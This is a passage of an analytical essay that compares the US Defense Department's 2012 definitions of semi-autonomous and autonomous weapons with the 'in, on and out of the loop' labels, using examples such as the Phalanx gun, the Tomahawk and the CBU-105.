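# Do the Pentagon's 2012 classes of weapon autonomy match "in, on and out of the loop"?

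## What the 2012 Directive defines and what the loop labels mean

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that can carry out parts of an attack by themselves. The first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect on 21 November 2012, and a reissue followed on 25 January 2023. Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the text for the reissue, describes the 2012 version in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* as the world's first policy on such systems. The directive's glossary defines three terms for weapons: semi-autonomous, autonomous and human-supervised autonomous. Campaigners, journalists and congressional researchers more often speak of a human "in the loop", "on the loop" or "out of the loop", and many of them treat these phrases as plain-English versions of the Pentagon's terms.

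Two weapons show why translating between the Directive's classes and the loop labels needs care. A pilot picks out an enemy aircraft and fires a heat-seeking missile at it. The missile then steers itself, and the pilot cannot call it back. The Directive's glossary classes such "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous, and so does the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for members of Congress. The Phalanx is a Gatling gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships against missiles and aircraft at close range. A sailor normally controls it directly. When more threats come in than a person can track, the sailor can switch the gun to an automatic mode, in which it engages them faster than a human could, and can switch it off again at any moment. Horowitz counts the Phalanx among existing autonomous weapon systems.

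The weapon that nobody can stop therefore has a less autonomous label than the one with an off switch. This looks backwards to anyone who thinks in terms of loops. The Directive names no weapons, so classifying one means applying its definitions, which use a different criterion from the one the loop labels suggest.

### What a directive is and whom it binds

A directive is one of several grades of internal Pentagon rule. *DoDD Standards*, the Department of Defense's drafting rules for directives, reserves them for subjects that need direct oversight by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense. A directive sets policy, assigns responsibilities and delegates authority, and it must not contain procedures. The 2012 directive is an order from the Department's leadership to its own organisation, signed by Ashton Carter as Deputy Secretary. Congress did not pass it, and the Department can rewrite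 it, but the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days.

The Directive binds the Office of the Secretary, the military departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the combatant commands that run operations, and the defence agencies. It does not bind the rest of the government. *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, pointed out that the Central Intelligence Agency was therefore exempt, at a time when it played an active part in drone strikes.

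Within the Department, the Directive covers a weapon's design, testing and use in combat. It applies to crewed and uncrewed platforms and to both lethal and non-lethal force. Its few exclusions include mines, cyber operations and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

The glossary defines its terms "for the purpose of this Directive". The Department needed to sort weapons in order to apply its own rules, above all the rule on which weapons need extra approval from senior officials, rather than to produce a general theory of machine autonomy. A term that works well for that purpose may still be a poor guide to what most people mean by "autonomous".

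### The steps of an attack

Military writers call the sequence from finding a target to hitting it the "kill chain". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) divides it into identifying, tracking and engaging a target. A finer division helps in reading the Directive, because its definitions depend on distinctions within the engaging step.

An attack begins when a sensor detects something, perhaps a radar echo or a patch of heat. Identification is working out what the object is, such as a bomber, an airliner or a flock of birds. Selection is the decision to attack that object out of all those detected. The weapon then fires, and something has to guide the munition until it arrives. At any point before impact, somebody may want to hold fire, break off the attack or send the munition somewhere harmless. The military calls the stretch from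 the decision to fire through to the effect an "engagement", a term that appears repeatedly in the 2012 glossary without a definition.

A person or a machine can perform each of these steps, and weapons divide them differently. With a wire-guided missile, the soldier does almost everything, including the steering. With a heat-seeking missile, the pilot chooses the target and the missile guides itself. In automatic mode, the Phalanx detects, chooses and fires, but a sailor can stop it. How autonomous a weapon is therefore depends on which step is considered most important, and the Directive gives that role to selection.

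### Two classes and one subclass

The Department of Defense defines target selection as the "determination" to engage a particular target or group of targets. Selection in this sense is a decision, distinct from finding or recognising a target. Software may track six aircraft, label them all hostile and rank them by threat without selecting any. Selection happens when a person or the machine decides to attack a particular aircraft.

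A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, after activation, "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected. Such a weapon may still be highly automated. It may acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, prioritize selected targets, time the shot, and home in on the target at the end, as long as a human keeps control over "the decision to select individual targets and specific target groups for engagement". The class also includes fire-and-forget munitions, provided that crews follow procedures meant to ensure that the munition finds only the targets they chose.

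An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". The word "further" implies that a person has already intervened at least once, by activating the weapon.

The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what its designers and users intend, while the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what it can do. A weapon that could choose its own targets, but whose crew only ever let it attack targets they have chosen, comes close to meeting both. Just Security reports that some weapons can now operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Neither definition depends on technical sophistication, so a crude machine that picks its own targets is autonomous and an advanced missile that flies only at what a pilot chose is not. The Congressional Research Service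 likewise grounds the definitions in the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets.

The remaining term, human-supervised autonomous weapon system, means an autonomous weapon system designed to give operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements", including when the weapon fails, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition requires that operators be able to stop the weapon. It does not require them to approve each shot, and it sets no minimum for how closely they must watch.

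Against the steps of an attack, the three definitions compare as follows.

| Step | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous | Human-supervised autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and identify | Machine may do it | Machine may do it | Machine may do it |
| Select | A person must do it | Machine can do it | Machine can do it |
| Fire | Machine may time the shot | Machine can do it | Machine can do it |
| Guide | Machine may do it | Machine may do it | Machine may do it |
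| Stop | Definition requires nothing | Definition requires nothing | Operators must be able to do it |

Under the Directive, the missile is semi-autonomous because the pilot chose the enemy aircraft it would attack. The Phalanx gun is autonomous because nobody aboard the ship chose which incoming missiles it would shoot at. The sailor can stop the gun and the pilot cannot stop the missile, but this difference does not affect whether either weapon is autonomous.

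The body of the Directive does include rules on stopping for both classes. Every weapon must have an interface with clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions, and a weapon that cannot finish an engagement in the time its users intended must break off or seek further human input. Neither rule gives the pilot a way to recall a missile in flight.

The table has three columns, but the Directive's glossary has only two classes. Its entry for autonomous weapon systems includes human-supervised ones, so these are a subclass of autonomous weapons rather than a class halfway between semi-autonomous and autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon changes class if engineers remove the human choice of target, whereas a human-supervised weapon that loses its override leaves the subclass but is still an autonomous weapon.

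The glossary also has no name for autonomous weapons that lack supervision. They are the weapons left in the autonomous class after excluding the supervised ones, so anyone discussing them separately has to borrow a term from elsewhere.

A reader who sees only the policy section could understandably mistake the Directive's classes for three steps on a ladder. That section comes ten pages before the definitions and lists semi-autonomous, human-supervised and autonomous systems one after another, each with the uses that need no senior review.

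The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps all three definitions almost word for word, mainly changing "human operator" to "operator" and "human-supervised" to "operator-supervised". On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Department to update the Directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Department does not appear to have published the new text yet.

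### A text without a loop

The word "loop" does not appear in the fifteen-page 2012 Directive. Horowitz says the policy leaves out "human in the loop" intentionally. His account is most reliable for the 2023 version, which his own office drafted. It is less certain why Carter's drafters avoided the phrase in 2012. The Pentagon does use it elsewhere. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, it promises to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to presidential decisions on using nuclear weapons.

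For other weapons, the Directive instead requires designers to build both autonomous and semi-autonomous systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not specify when they must exercise that judgment. Horowitz reads this as calling for an informed human decision before the use of force. A commander who authorises a mission and an operator who launches the weapon can both exercise that judgment before the weapon has found a target. Horowitz objects to loop language because it wrongly implies continuous human oversight of each weapon, which even existing conventional weapons lack.

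He reads the standard as an official defending a policy he helped to write, and critics found it vague from the start. In their 2013 review, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic wondered whether one operator managing a dozen weapons would satisfy it, which the text does not specify. The dispute is about how much judgment is enough, and both sides can argue it without the word "loop".

### The three loop labels

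The term "loop" comes from control engineering, where a system senses, acts and then senses the result. Military writers adopted it for the cycle of finding and attacking targets. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) discusses this borrowing in the context of the long history of machines taking over human functions.

The definitions in Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), also written with the Harvard clinic, did the most to establish the labels in public debate. The report came out two days before the Directive and argued for a ban on weapons that could attack without human intervention. The two organisations presented the labels as a common way to divide robotic weapons by the amount of human involvement.

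Human-in-the-loop weapons are robots that can select targets and use force "only with a human command". Human-on-the-loop weapons can do so "under the oversight of a human operator who can override the robots' actions". Human-out-of-the-loop weapons can do so "without any human input or interaction".

Unlike the Directive's terms, the three loop labels rank weapons by human involvement. Each weapon gets one label, and the human role shrinks from commanding the weapon (in the loop) to overseeing it (on the loop) to nothing (out of the loop). Every definition groups selecting a target with delivering force, so the labels have no separate place for a weapon whose operator chooses the target and then loses all control over the delivery.

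The two schemes also differ in scope. Human Rights Watch applied the loop labels to "robotic weapons", meaning unmanned ones, from remote-controlled drones to machines with complete autonomy. The Directive also covers weapons aboard crewed ships and aircraft. It includes a missile carried by a piloted fighter, for example, which may not count as a robotic weapon in Human Rights Watch's sense.

*Losing Humanity* sought to ban "fully autonomous" weapons, a term that covered every out-of-the-loop weapon and any on-the-loop weapon with so little human supervision that the weapon is in effect out of the loop. A note cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured developing such weapons under conditions. He wrote that oversight would fail if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp to approve an engagement". Human Rights Watch therefore uses the quality of supervision to decide whether a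 weapon is fully autonomous, whereas the Pentagon calls a weapon autonomous if it can select and engage targets by itself, however well it is supervised. A Phalanx in automatic mode is autonomous under the Directive even with an attentive sailor at the controls, but Human Rights Watch did not regard defensive guns of this kind as fully autonomous weapons.

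## Who equated the classes with the loop labels, and what the equation claims

Campaigners paired the two sets of terms within about five months of the Directive's release. In April 2013 Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published a review of the new policy that matches the terms one by one. A weapon that needs a human command to select targets and deliver force, "such as today's armed drones", is human-in-the-loop in their vocabulary and semi-autonomous in the Pentagon's. They call the Directive's human-supervised autonomous weapon system the "counterpart" to the human-on-the-loop weapon, and match human-out-of-the-loop weapons with autonomous weapon systems.

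The two organisations noted that the last of the three pairs does not fit, because the Pentagon's "autonomous" class also includes supervised systems. They missed a smaller error in another pair. They describe semi-autonomous weapons as engaging specific targets "or types of targets" that an operator has selected, but the Directive's wording is "specific target groups". A type is much broader than a group, and the 2023 reissue explicitly rules out types.

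The review also credits the Directive with a "basic requirement" that a human be "in the loop" when decisions are made to use lethal force. The 2012 text has no such requirement. It calls for appropriate levels of human judgment, and it lets supervised weapons pick and engage incoming threats around crewed bases and vehicles without a command for each shot. By Human Rights Watch's definitions, the human there is on the loop. The review describes that permission accurately a few paragraphs later. The two organisations use "in the loop" strictly when sorting weapons, but here they were probably using it loosely to mean that a person takes part somewhere in the decision.

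Another campaigner, Gubrud (2012), was less generous in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control six days after the release. He thought the policy looked at first glance like "a stony rejection" of calls for a ban, and he read it as presuming that the United States would build autonomous weapons.

Lawyers adopted the same vocabulary. The full title of Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the loop* (2013) uses that phrase alongside "autonomous weapon systems". *Autonomous Weapons and the Law of Armed Conflict*, by a West Point cadet, defines all three loop labels and, like Human Rights Watch, notes that the Pentagon's definition of autonomy includes systems with an override.

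### Scharre and Horowitz redefine the labels

Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz took up the question in February 2015, when both were at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Scharre had led the Pentagon working group that drafted the 2012 Directive, according to the introduction to Scharre (2023), his commentary on the reissue. Horowitz's office later rewrote the Directive.

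Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, use the loop labels in two different ways. Early in the paper, they equate the labels with degrees of autonomy as a description of how people talk about machines in general. People often call a machine "semiautonomous", or say it has a human in the loop, if it performs a function for a while and then waits for human input. They call it human-supervised, or on the loop, if a person monitors it and can step in, and fully autonomous, or out of the loop, if nobody can step in.

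That usage would, awkwardly, class a homing missile in flight as out of the loop, because the missile does not wait for input and the pilot cannot intervene. Scharre and Horowitz accept that such a missile is "autonomous" in the sense that the pilot can no longer recall or control it. They do not think this makes it an autonomous weapon, because they hold that the word means nothing until somebody names the task. They point out that a mine and a toaster both have the human "out of the loop" once activated but have little else in common.

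They therefore redefine the labels for a single task, selecting and engaging specific targets. A human is now in the loop if the weapon engages only targets "that a human has decided are to be engaged". The human is on the loop if the weapon chooses the targets and a person can monitor and halt it, and out of the loop if the weapon chooses them and nobody can. The first definition no longer requires the weapon to wait for human input, so they can file every kind of guided munition under "in the loop", from GPS-guided bombs back to the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War that ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller.

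With these definitions the equation is nearly true, but only because Scharre and Horowitz wrote the Directive's criterion into the labels. That is a legitimate way to clarify terms, but it isn't evidence that the ordinary phrase "human in the loop" already meant what the Pentagon means by "semi-autonomous".

Scharre and Horowitz also changed the Pentagon's definitions. The Directive calls a weapon autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets without further human intervention, whereas their version covers weapons *intended to* attack targets that no person has specifically chosen. In a footnote explaining the change, they responded to the argument by Gubrud and others that a homing munition's seeker in effect selects a target. If this were so, they wrote, autonomous weapons would be nearly three-quarters of a century old and the whole debate "a lot of fuss for nothing". They also suggested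 replacing "autonomous" with "human-targeted" and "self-targeted" weapons, terms that refer only to who chooses the target.

The revised definitions spread more widely than the reasons for them. In April 2015, *Autonomous Weapons at the UN* (Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler, 2015) presented the definitions to diplomats preparing for talks in Geneva. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* presented the loop labels to general readers as useful shared terminology for military robots.

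Not everybody in the field used the labels as Scharre and Horowitz did. Their appendix reprints a passage from an April 2013 report by Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. Heyns wrote that people who set a robot's goals and decide when to activate it remain part of a "wider loop", even when the robot is fully autonomous. He also warned that robots often decide in nanoseconds, so a supervisor may be unable to use an override in practice, and that humans are then "de facto out of the loop". The Directive's test is only whether engineers *designed* the weapon so that operators can intervene in time. A weapon might pass that test and still leave humans out of the loop by Heyns's account.

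### The version that Congress reads

Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service published the first version of the *Defense Primer* on 27 March 2019. Version 15 followed on 26 March 2026. In 2019 Sayler wrote that lethal autonomous weapon systems "generally do not yet exist" and that the United States had none in its inventory. By 2026 she wrote only that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the country had developed any.

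The sentences that match the Pentagon's classes with the loop labels are identical in the two versions. Sayler quotes the Directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system and adds that this concept "is also known as 'human out of the loop' or 'full autonomy'". She writes that the Directive "contrasts" these weapons with human-supervised, or "human on the loop", ones. "Another category" is semi-autonomous, or "human in the loop", weapons, which include fire-and-forget weapons. The 2026 version keeps the 2012 phrase "human operator", although the reissued Directive had dropped the word "human", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted at the time.

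The statement about a contrast misdescribes the definitions, since both glossaries put supervised weapons inside the autonomous class. Sayler may have had in mind the policy section of the Department of Defense text, which permits different uses for supervised weapons and other autonomous weapons. But she places the contrast among the definitions, and a Phalanx gun in automatic mode satisfies both the one she labels "out of the loop" and the one she labels "on the loop". Her 2019 statement that the United States had no "out of the loop" weapons in its inventory is true only if supervised weapons do not count, since the Navy had carried Phalanx on its ships for nearly four decades.

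Her statement about fire-and-forget weapons is half right. The Directive does class these munitions as semi-autonomous. The words "in the loop" are Sayler's addition, and her summary loses three qualifications on the way:

- Sayler leaves out the condition that crews follow set procedures, which the Directive calls tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs).
- She describes the munitions as striking "human-identified" targets. The Directive lets the machine do the identifying and requires a person to do the selecting.
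- Semi-autonomous weapons, in her quotation, "only engage" targets that a human has selected. The Directive's phrase is "is intended to only engage", which describes a purpose and guarantees nothing about the result.

Sayler's source for the loop labels is uncertain. Her description of supervised weapons, whose operators can "monitor and halt" an engagement, is closer to Scharre and Horowitz's wording than to the Directive's, which does not mention monitoring. A Kelley Sayler also co-wrote the 2015 briefing for diplomats with them. If the labels came from that group, the primer repeats them without the redefinition that made them fit the Directive's classes.

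The most recent and most cautious version of the equation is Noah Tan's, published in Just Security in July 2026. He says that human-in-the-loop "roughly matches" the semi-autonomous category and that human-on-the-loop is "closest to" the operator-supervised one. He offers no match for "out of the loop" because he describes the academic debate as using only the other two labels. He complains that people use such terms interchangeably, but he comes close to doing so himself when he discusses the Altius, a drone made by the American arms company Anduril. Anduril markets it as having an "operator on the loop", and Tan notes that the Pentagon calls such weapons operator-supervised. He then cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive described operators making the final call on each attack, and concludes that the human is "in" the loop and that the drone is reportedly run as a semi-autonomous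 weapon.

### Three claims of different strength

These writers make three different claims. Sayler's "also known as" implies that the terms **mean the same thing**, so that calling a weapon semi-autonomous is another way of saying that a human is in the loop. Human Rights Watch gives each label a "counterpart", which is better read as claiming that the terms **cover the same weapons**, apart from the exception it noted. Tan claims only that the labels are **a rough guide**.

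A geometric example shows the difference between the first two. "Triangle with equal sides" and "triangle with equal angles" have different meanings, but every triangle that fits one description fits the other. The Directive's classes and the loop labels could likewise have different definitions but happen to sort all existing weapons the same way.

Different evidence would therefore refute each claim. An imaginary weapon that fits one term but not its partner is enough to show that the meanings differ, while only a real one can show that the terms cover different weapons. A rough guide fails only if exceptions are common or include the weapons that people most need to classify correctly.

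Pairing "autonomous" with "out of the loop" already fails both of the stronger claims, because Phalanx is a real weapon that is autonomous under the Directive and has a sailor supervising it. Pairing "out of the loop" only with unsupervised autonomous weapons would avoid this problem. Human Rights Watch's caveat suggests this narrower pairing, which is fairer to test.

### Four questions to ask of any weapon

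People can't settle whether a weapon is "really" in the loop while they define the loop differently. It helps to set aside both the Pentagon's classes and the loop labels and describe who selects the target, how narrowly, how long before impact, and whether anyone can stop the attack once the target is selected.

*Who selects the target?* Selecting a target here means deciding to attack it, as in the Directive. Scharre and Horowitz give the example of a pilot fighting an aircraft too far away to see. A computer identifies the aircraft, typically from radar data. The pilot considers its altitude, speed and response to friend-or-foe signals, then decides whether to fire. The pilot therefore selects the target, even though the computer identifies it.

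A person may choose a target as specific as one aircraft or a particular formation of tanks, or may choose only an area and a kind of object to attack there. Loitering munitions, which fly a search pattern until they find something to hit, work in the second way. The person who launches one knows that it will attack, say, enemy radars, but not which radar.

Scharre and Horowitz compare the flight times of two weapons that destroy radars. HARM, an American missile, has a maximum range of 90 kilometres and flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, can cover 500 kilometres at 185 kilometres an hour, which takes at least 2.7 hours. A crew that fires a HARM without a specific radar in mind will probably waste it, while the Harpy has time to search for one, even if its sensor is no better. But flight time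 alone does not determine whether a person or the weapon selected the target. A cruise missile can fly for several hours to a location that a person chose, and the situation there may change on the way.

Whether anyone can stop an attack after launch depends on the weapon. The Block IV Tomahawk cruise missile has a communications link that lets its controllers retarget it in flight, which they can't do with a fire-and-forget missile.

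The Directive's definitions and the loop labels make use of different questions.

| Question | Directive's definitions | Human Rights Watch's loop labels |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the target? | Separates semi-autonomous from autonomous | Matters, but only together with who commands the use of force |
| How narrowly? | A person must select individual targets or specific target groups for a weapon to be semi-autonomous | No role |
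| How long before impact? | No role | No role |
| Can anyone stop the attack? | Separates supervised weapons from other autonomous ones | Separates "on" from "out of" the loop |

The equation is most likely to fail where the two columns differ. For example, a person may choose a target precisely but then have no way to call the weapon back, or may command an attack on a kind of target without choosing a particular one.

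## Semi-autonomous as "in the loop": fire-and-forget missiles

"Semi-autonomous" and "in the loop" match best when the person firing can see the target. For example, a gunner sees three trucks on a thermal display, marks the middle one, lets the missile's seeker lock on to it, and fires. The weapon is semi-autonomous under the Directive because a person selected an individual target. It is "in the loop" as Human Rights Watch defines the phrase because it used force only on a human command. The launcher also fits the everyday sense of a machine that stops and waits for human input, because it did not launch the missile until the gunner pressed the trigger.

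The gunner may have no way to stop the missile once it is in flight. This hardly matters, because the seeker locked on while the gunner could still check that it had the right truck, and little is likely to change in the seconds before impact. Some drones work similarly. According to Just Security, operators flew earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, for almost the whole attack and gave up control only at the final dive. The munition's guidance could pursue the chosen target even if the data link failed.

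A soldier who steers a missile by wire all the way to the target is more firmly in the loop than a gunner who launches a fire-and-forget missile. But the Directive excludes hand-steered munitions, so weapons under the closest human control fall outside the semi-autonomous class. This mismatch is harmless because nobody disputes that a person controls such weapons.

### Firing at a target beyond the seeker's range

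"Semi-autonomous" matches "in the loop" less closely for missiles whose seekers cannot detect the target at launch. With a "lock-on-after-launch" munition, the crew fires towards where they expect the target to be, and the seeker looks for it in flight. Mark Gubrud, the campaigner who wrote about the Directive six days after its release, later pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that many existing missiles work this way (Gubrud 2015).

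The anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile is a well-documented example. It entered service on US surface ships in 1982 and on submarines a year later, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. Naval Gazing's *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), an article on a naval history blog, explains how crews found targets for it. An attack went roughly as follows:

1. A satellite, a patrol aircraft or a direction-finder detected an enemy ship. Navy computers combined such reports, estimated where the ship had gone since, and passed the result to the firing vessel by satellite link. This usually took less than an hour.
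2. The crew planned a route that gave the missile the best chance of finding the target rather than an innocent merchant ship, and launched it.
3. The missile flew towards the area. The firing ship had no sensor that could see so far and no means of sending the missile a new position.
4. At a distance that the crew had programmed, the seeker began its radar search.
5. The seeker locked on to a ship it had detected.
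6. The missile hit that ship, or missed.

A Navy training text on Navy Advancement describes the programmed switch-on. The reference page *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk* adds that the missile flew a "serpentine" pattern, listening for enemy radar emissions and using its own radar to lock on.

Nobody could change the outcome after launch. The crew chose the ship, route and search area beforehand, but the missile later locked on to a target without them, and that lock determined what it hit. Tomahawks cruise at roughly 880 kilometres an hour, so a shot at the full effective range of about 250 nautical miles took around half an hour. A warship making 30 knots covers 15 nautical miles in that time. If the sighting report was already an hour old at launch, the ship could be 45 nautical miles from its reported position. The Navy's estimates of course and speed reduced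 this uncertainty, but only if the enemy captain did not turn.

A data link lets people intervene later in an attack. Defense Industry Daily's *Tomahawk's Chops* reports that the Block IV Tomahawk can hit moving targets in some circumstances using updates, which are normally sent through fleet headquarters. A crew with a link can correct an outdated target position or call off the attack. But a weapon does not need a link to be semi-autonomous. The Directive's rule on lost communications applies to semi-autonomous weapons carried on unmanned platforms, and it governs what the weapon may do without a link rather than requiring one.

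### The fire-and-forget clause

The Directive's glossary counts fire-and-forget and lock-on-after-launch homing munitions as semi-autonomous if they "rely on TTPs" (tactics, techniques and procedures) "to maximize the probability" that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its "acquisition basket" are individual targets or specific target groups that an operator selected. The acquisition basket is the area in which the seeker can detect a target and lock on to it. For the anti-ship Tomahawk, it was the patch of sea that the radar covered at the start of its search.

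The crew may have no contact with the missile at the moment the condition concerns, so any steps they take to meet it must come before launch. Their procedures might, for instance, tell them to fire only on fresh reports or to hold fire when other ships are close to the target. The Department of Defense requires the military services to certify that operators have trained in these procedures, and it requires commanders to use each weapon in line with its procedures and with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous. A crew that ignored the procedures and fired the same missile into an area to see what it found could hardly claim to be using it as a semi-autonomous weapon.

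The clause sets no minimum probability. Crews must maximize the chance that the basket holds only what they selected, but the best achievable chance depends on how good their information is. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) repeats the clause almost word for word without adding a minimum. Its definition of failure explains that minimizing the probability of failure means reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk by never firing, but it gives no such explanation of "maximize". A sensible reader would probably assume that the same standard applies, but the text leaves the services to decide what is acceptable.

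The clause also covers only "targets" in the basket. A hospital ship is presumably not a target, so its presence would not breach the clause, even if the seeker might lock on to it. Other parts of the 2012 text address that danger by requiring operators to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, and by defining damage to anything they did not intend to attack as an "unintended engagement". These provisions set duties for people and goals for engineers, but they do not affect the weapon's class.

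The Department also included "guided munitions that can independently select and discriminate targets" in what the 2012 Directive covers, a phrase that fits awkwardly with the clause. Scharre and Horowitz later rejected the argument that a homing seeker in effect selects its target, but the drafters, whom Scharre led, evidently accepted that some munitions can select targets. Such a munition stays out of the autonomous class only because its users intend it to attack the targets they selected and follow procedures to make that likely.

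### What the probability depends on

A simplified calculation shows how much the clause leaves to circumstances. The figures here are illustrative and do not describe a real missile.

Suppose a crew selects one vehicle from a report whose position errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ both north–south and east–west. The seeker's basket is a circle of radius R centred on the reported position. The chance that the vehicle is inside the circle is 1 − exp(−R²/2σ²). If R is 500 metres and σ is 250 metres, the chance is about 0.86.

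The clause also requires the basket to be free of other targets. If objects the seeker could mistake for the vehicle are scattered at random, with an average of λ per square kilometre, a basket of radius R holds λπR² of them on average, and the chance that it holds none is exp(−λπR²). At 0.5 objects per square kilometre, a basket with a 500-metre radius holds about 0.39 on average and has about a 0.68 chance of holding none.

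If the two chances are independent, the probability that the basket contains the selected vehicle and nothing like it is their product, about 0.58.

| Situation | Basket radius (R) | Location error (σ) | Similar objects per km² (λ) | Target in basket | No similar object | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 500 m | 250 m | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Target may have moved | 500 m | 500 m | 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
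| Wider basket | 1 km | 250 m | 0.5 | over 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Wider basket, target may have moved | 1 km | 500 m | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Same, but in emptier country | 1 km | 500 m | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.74 |

The location error is larger if the vehicle may have moved since the report. If the error doubles to 500 metres, the chance that the vehicle is still in the basket falls from 0.86 to 0.39. In the starting case, a seeker with a wider view would almost certainly find the vehicle, but a circle of 1 kilometre has four times the area and so contains four times as many other objects, which lowers the overall probability to 0.21. A wider basket therefore helps when the report is old but hurts when the area is crowded.

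A crew could comply fully with the clause and still have poor odds. In the starting case, the best basket radius is about 475 metres, which gives a probability of 0.59. If the vehicle may have moved, the best radius is about 640 metres, and the probability is only 0.29. To improve these odds, the crew would need a fresher report or emptier ground. Otherwise, they would have to hold fire.

Some of the remaining outcomes are worse than others. In the starting case, there is a 9% chance that the basket is empty and the missile is wasted. There is a 28% chance that the basket contains both the selected vehicle and something similar, so the seeker has to pick between them. There is a 4% chance that the basket contains only the wrong objects, and this rises to about 20% when the vehicle may have moved. A missile that locks on when only the wrong objects are there will attack something that nobody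 selected, even though a person selected a target and ordered the launch just as in the cases that go well.

Enemy vehicles travel in groups, so a similar object is more likely to be close to the target than the model's random scatter implies. But a good seeker may be able to ignore most other objects, which has the same effect as lowering λ. The last row of the table shows how much this can help.

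### Missiles at the border of the class

A 1980s simulation of the anti-ship Tomahawk provides a rough check on the model. Naval Gazing reports that 139 missiles scored 17 hits on the intended ship, 53 on other enemy ships and 8 on neutral ships. The Navy's goal was for 90% to hit the original target. Of the 78 missiles that hit anything, fewer than a quarter hit the intended ship. The article does not describe the scenario, so the result may depend heavily on how crowded the simulated sea was. Naval Gazing does not consider the result a disaster, since half the missiles hit some enemy vessel. That is a reasonable way to judge the missile's military value, but not to classify it if its class depends on hitting the ship that a person selected.

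The Pentagon never had to classify this missile under the Directive, because the Navy withdrew it from service soon after the Cold War ended. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Robert Work (2021), Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2014 to 2017, classifies it as autonomous. He calls it a "bounded search" weapon, one that searches for targets within a set area. When the missile found nothing at the target ship's expected position, it searched the waters that the ship could have reached at top speed since launch.

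Work's classification is sensible but hard to derive from the Directive. The crew fired at a particular ship that somebody had detected, intending to hit it. But the fire-and-forget clause refers to a single moment, when the seeker activates, whereas the Tomahawk moved its basket across the sea until it found something. Like using a bigger basket, searching makes the missile more likely to find the right ship but also more likely to find another one first. The clause does not specify how much searching makes a semi-autonomous missile autonomous.

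The Pentagon gave a different answer for a newer weapon, the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which it classes as semi-autonomous. The missile was about to enter production when Gubrud wrote about it. A promotional video from its maker, Lockheed Martin, showed it steering around unexpected threats, searching for an enemy fleet and picking out one ship among several, all without human contact. In December 2013 Gubrud asked officials at a Pentagon robotics event whether the missile was an autonomous weapon, and they did not answer. John Markoff of the *New York Times* later obtained confirmation of the semi-autonomous classification.

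A promotional video is weak evidence of what a missile can do, and Gubrud is a critic who wants to ban this one. Still, the classification is consistent with the Directive if a person chooses the ship and the missile is good at recognising it. Better recognition makes the missile more likely to attack the ship the person selected, though it also means that the machine does more of the matching between that choice and an actual ship. In the calculation above, better recognition would lower λ and make a wide search much safer. But a missile flying into an enemy fleet has several valid targets in its basket, including ships that nobody chose. On a strict reading, the clause covers such a missile only if the procedures keep the other ships out of the seeker's view or if the operator selected the whole fleet as a group.

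Work's other main example is the CBU-105, a guided dispenser that US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. It flies to a group of vehicles that a person has selected and releases 40 small munitions called skeets. Each skeet uses laser and infrared sensors to find and attack an armoured vehicle within seconds of its release. Work counts the CBU-105 as semi-autonomous because a human selected the group. He later explains that putting a human in the loop would take 40 operators, each watching one skeet and permitting or aborting its attack.

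Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, describes a weapon as semi-autonomous and also as lacking a human in the loop. His usage conflicts with that of the Congressional Research Service, which implies that "semi-autonomous" and "in the loop" mean the same thing. Work uses "in the loop" for a weapon that performs one step of an attack and then waits for a person to act before it continues, which a homing missile does not do after launch.

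### Does choosing the target beforehand put a person in the loop?

Those who equate semi-autonomous with "in the loop" can reasonably reply that a person chose the target and the missile merely carried out that choice. An archer is still responsible for an arrow after letting go of the string. On this view, if a human decides to attack, a human is in the loop, whatever happens in the minutes after launch.

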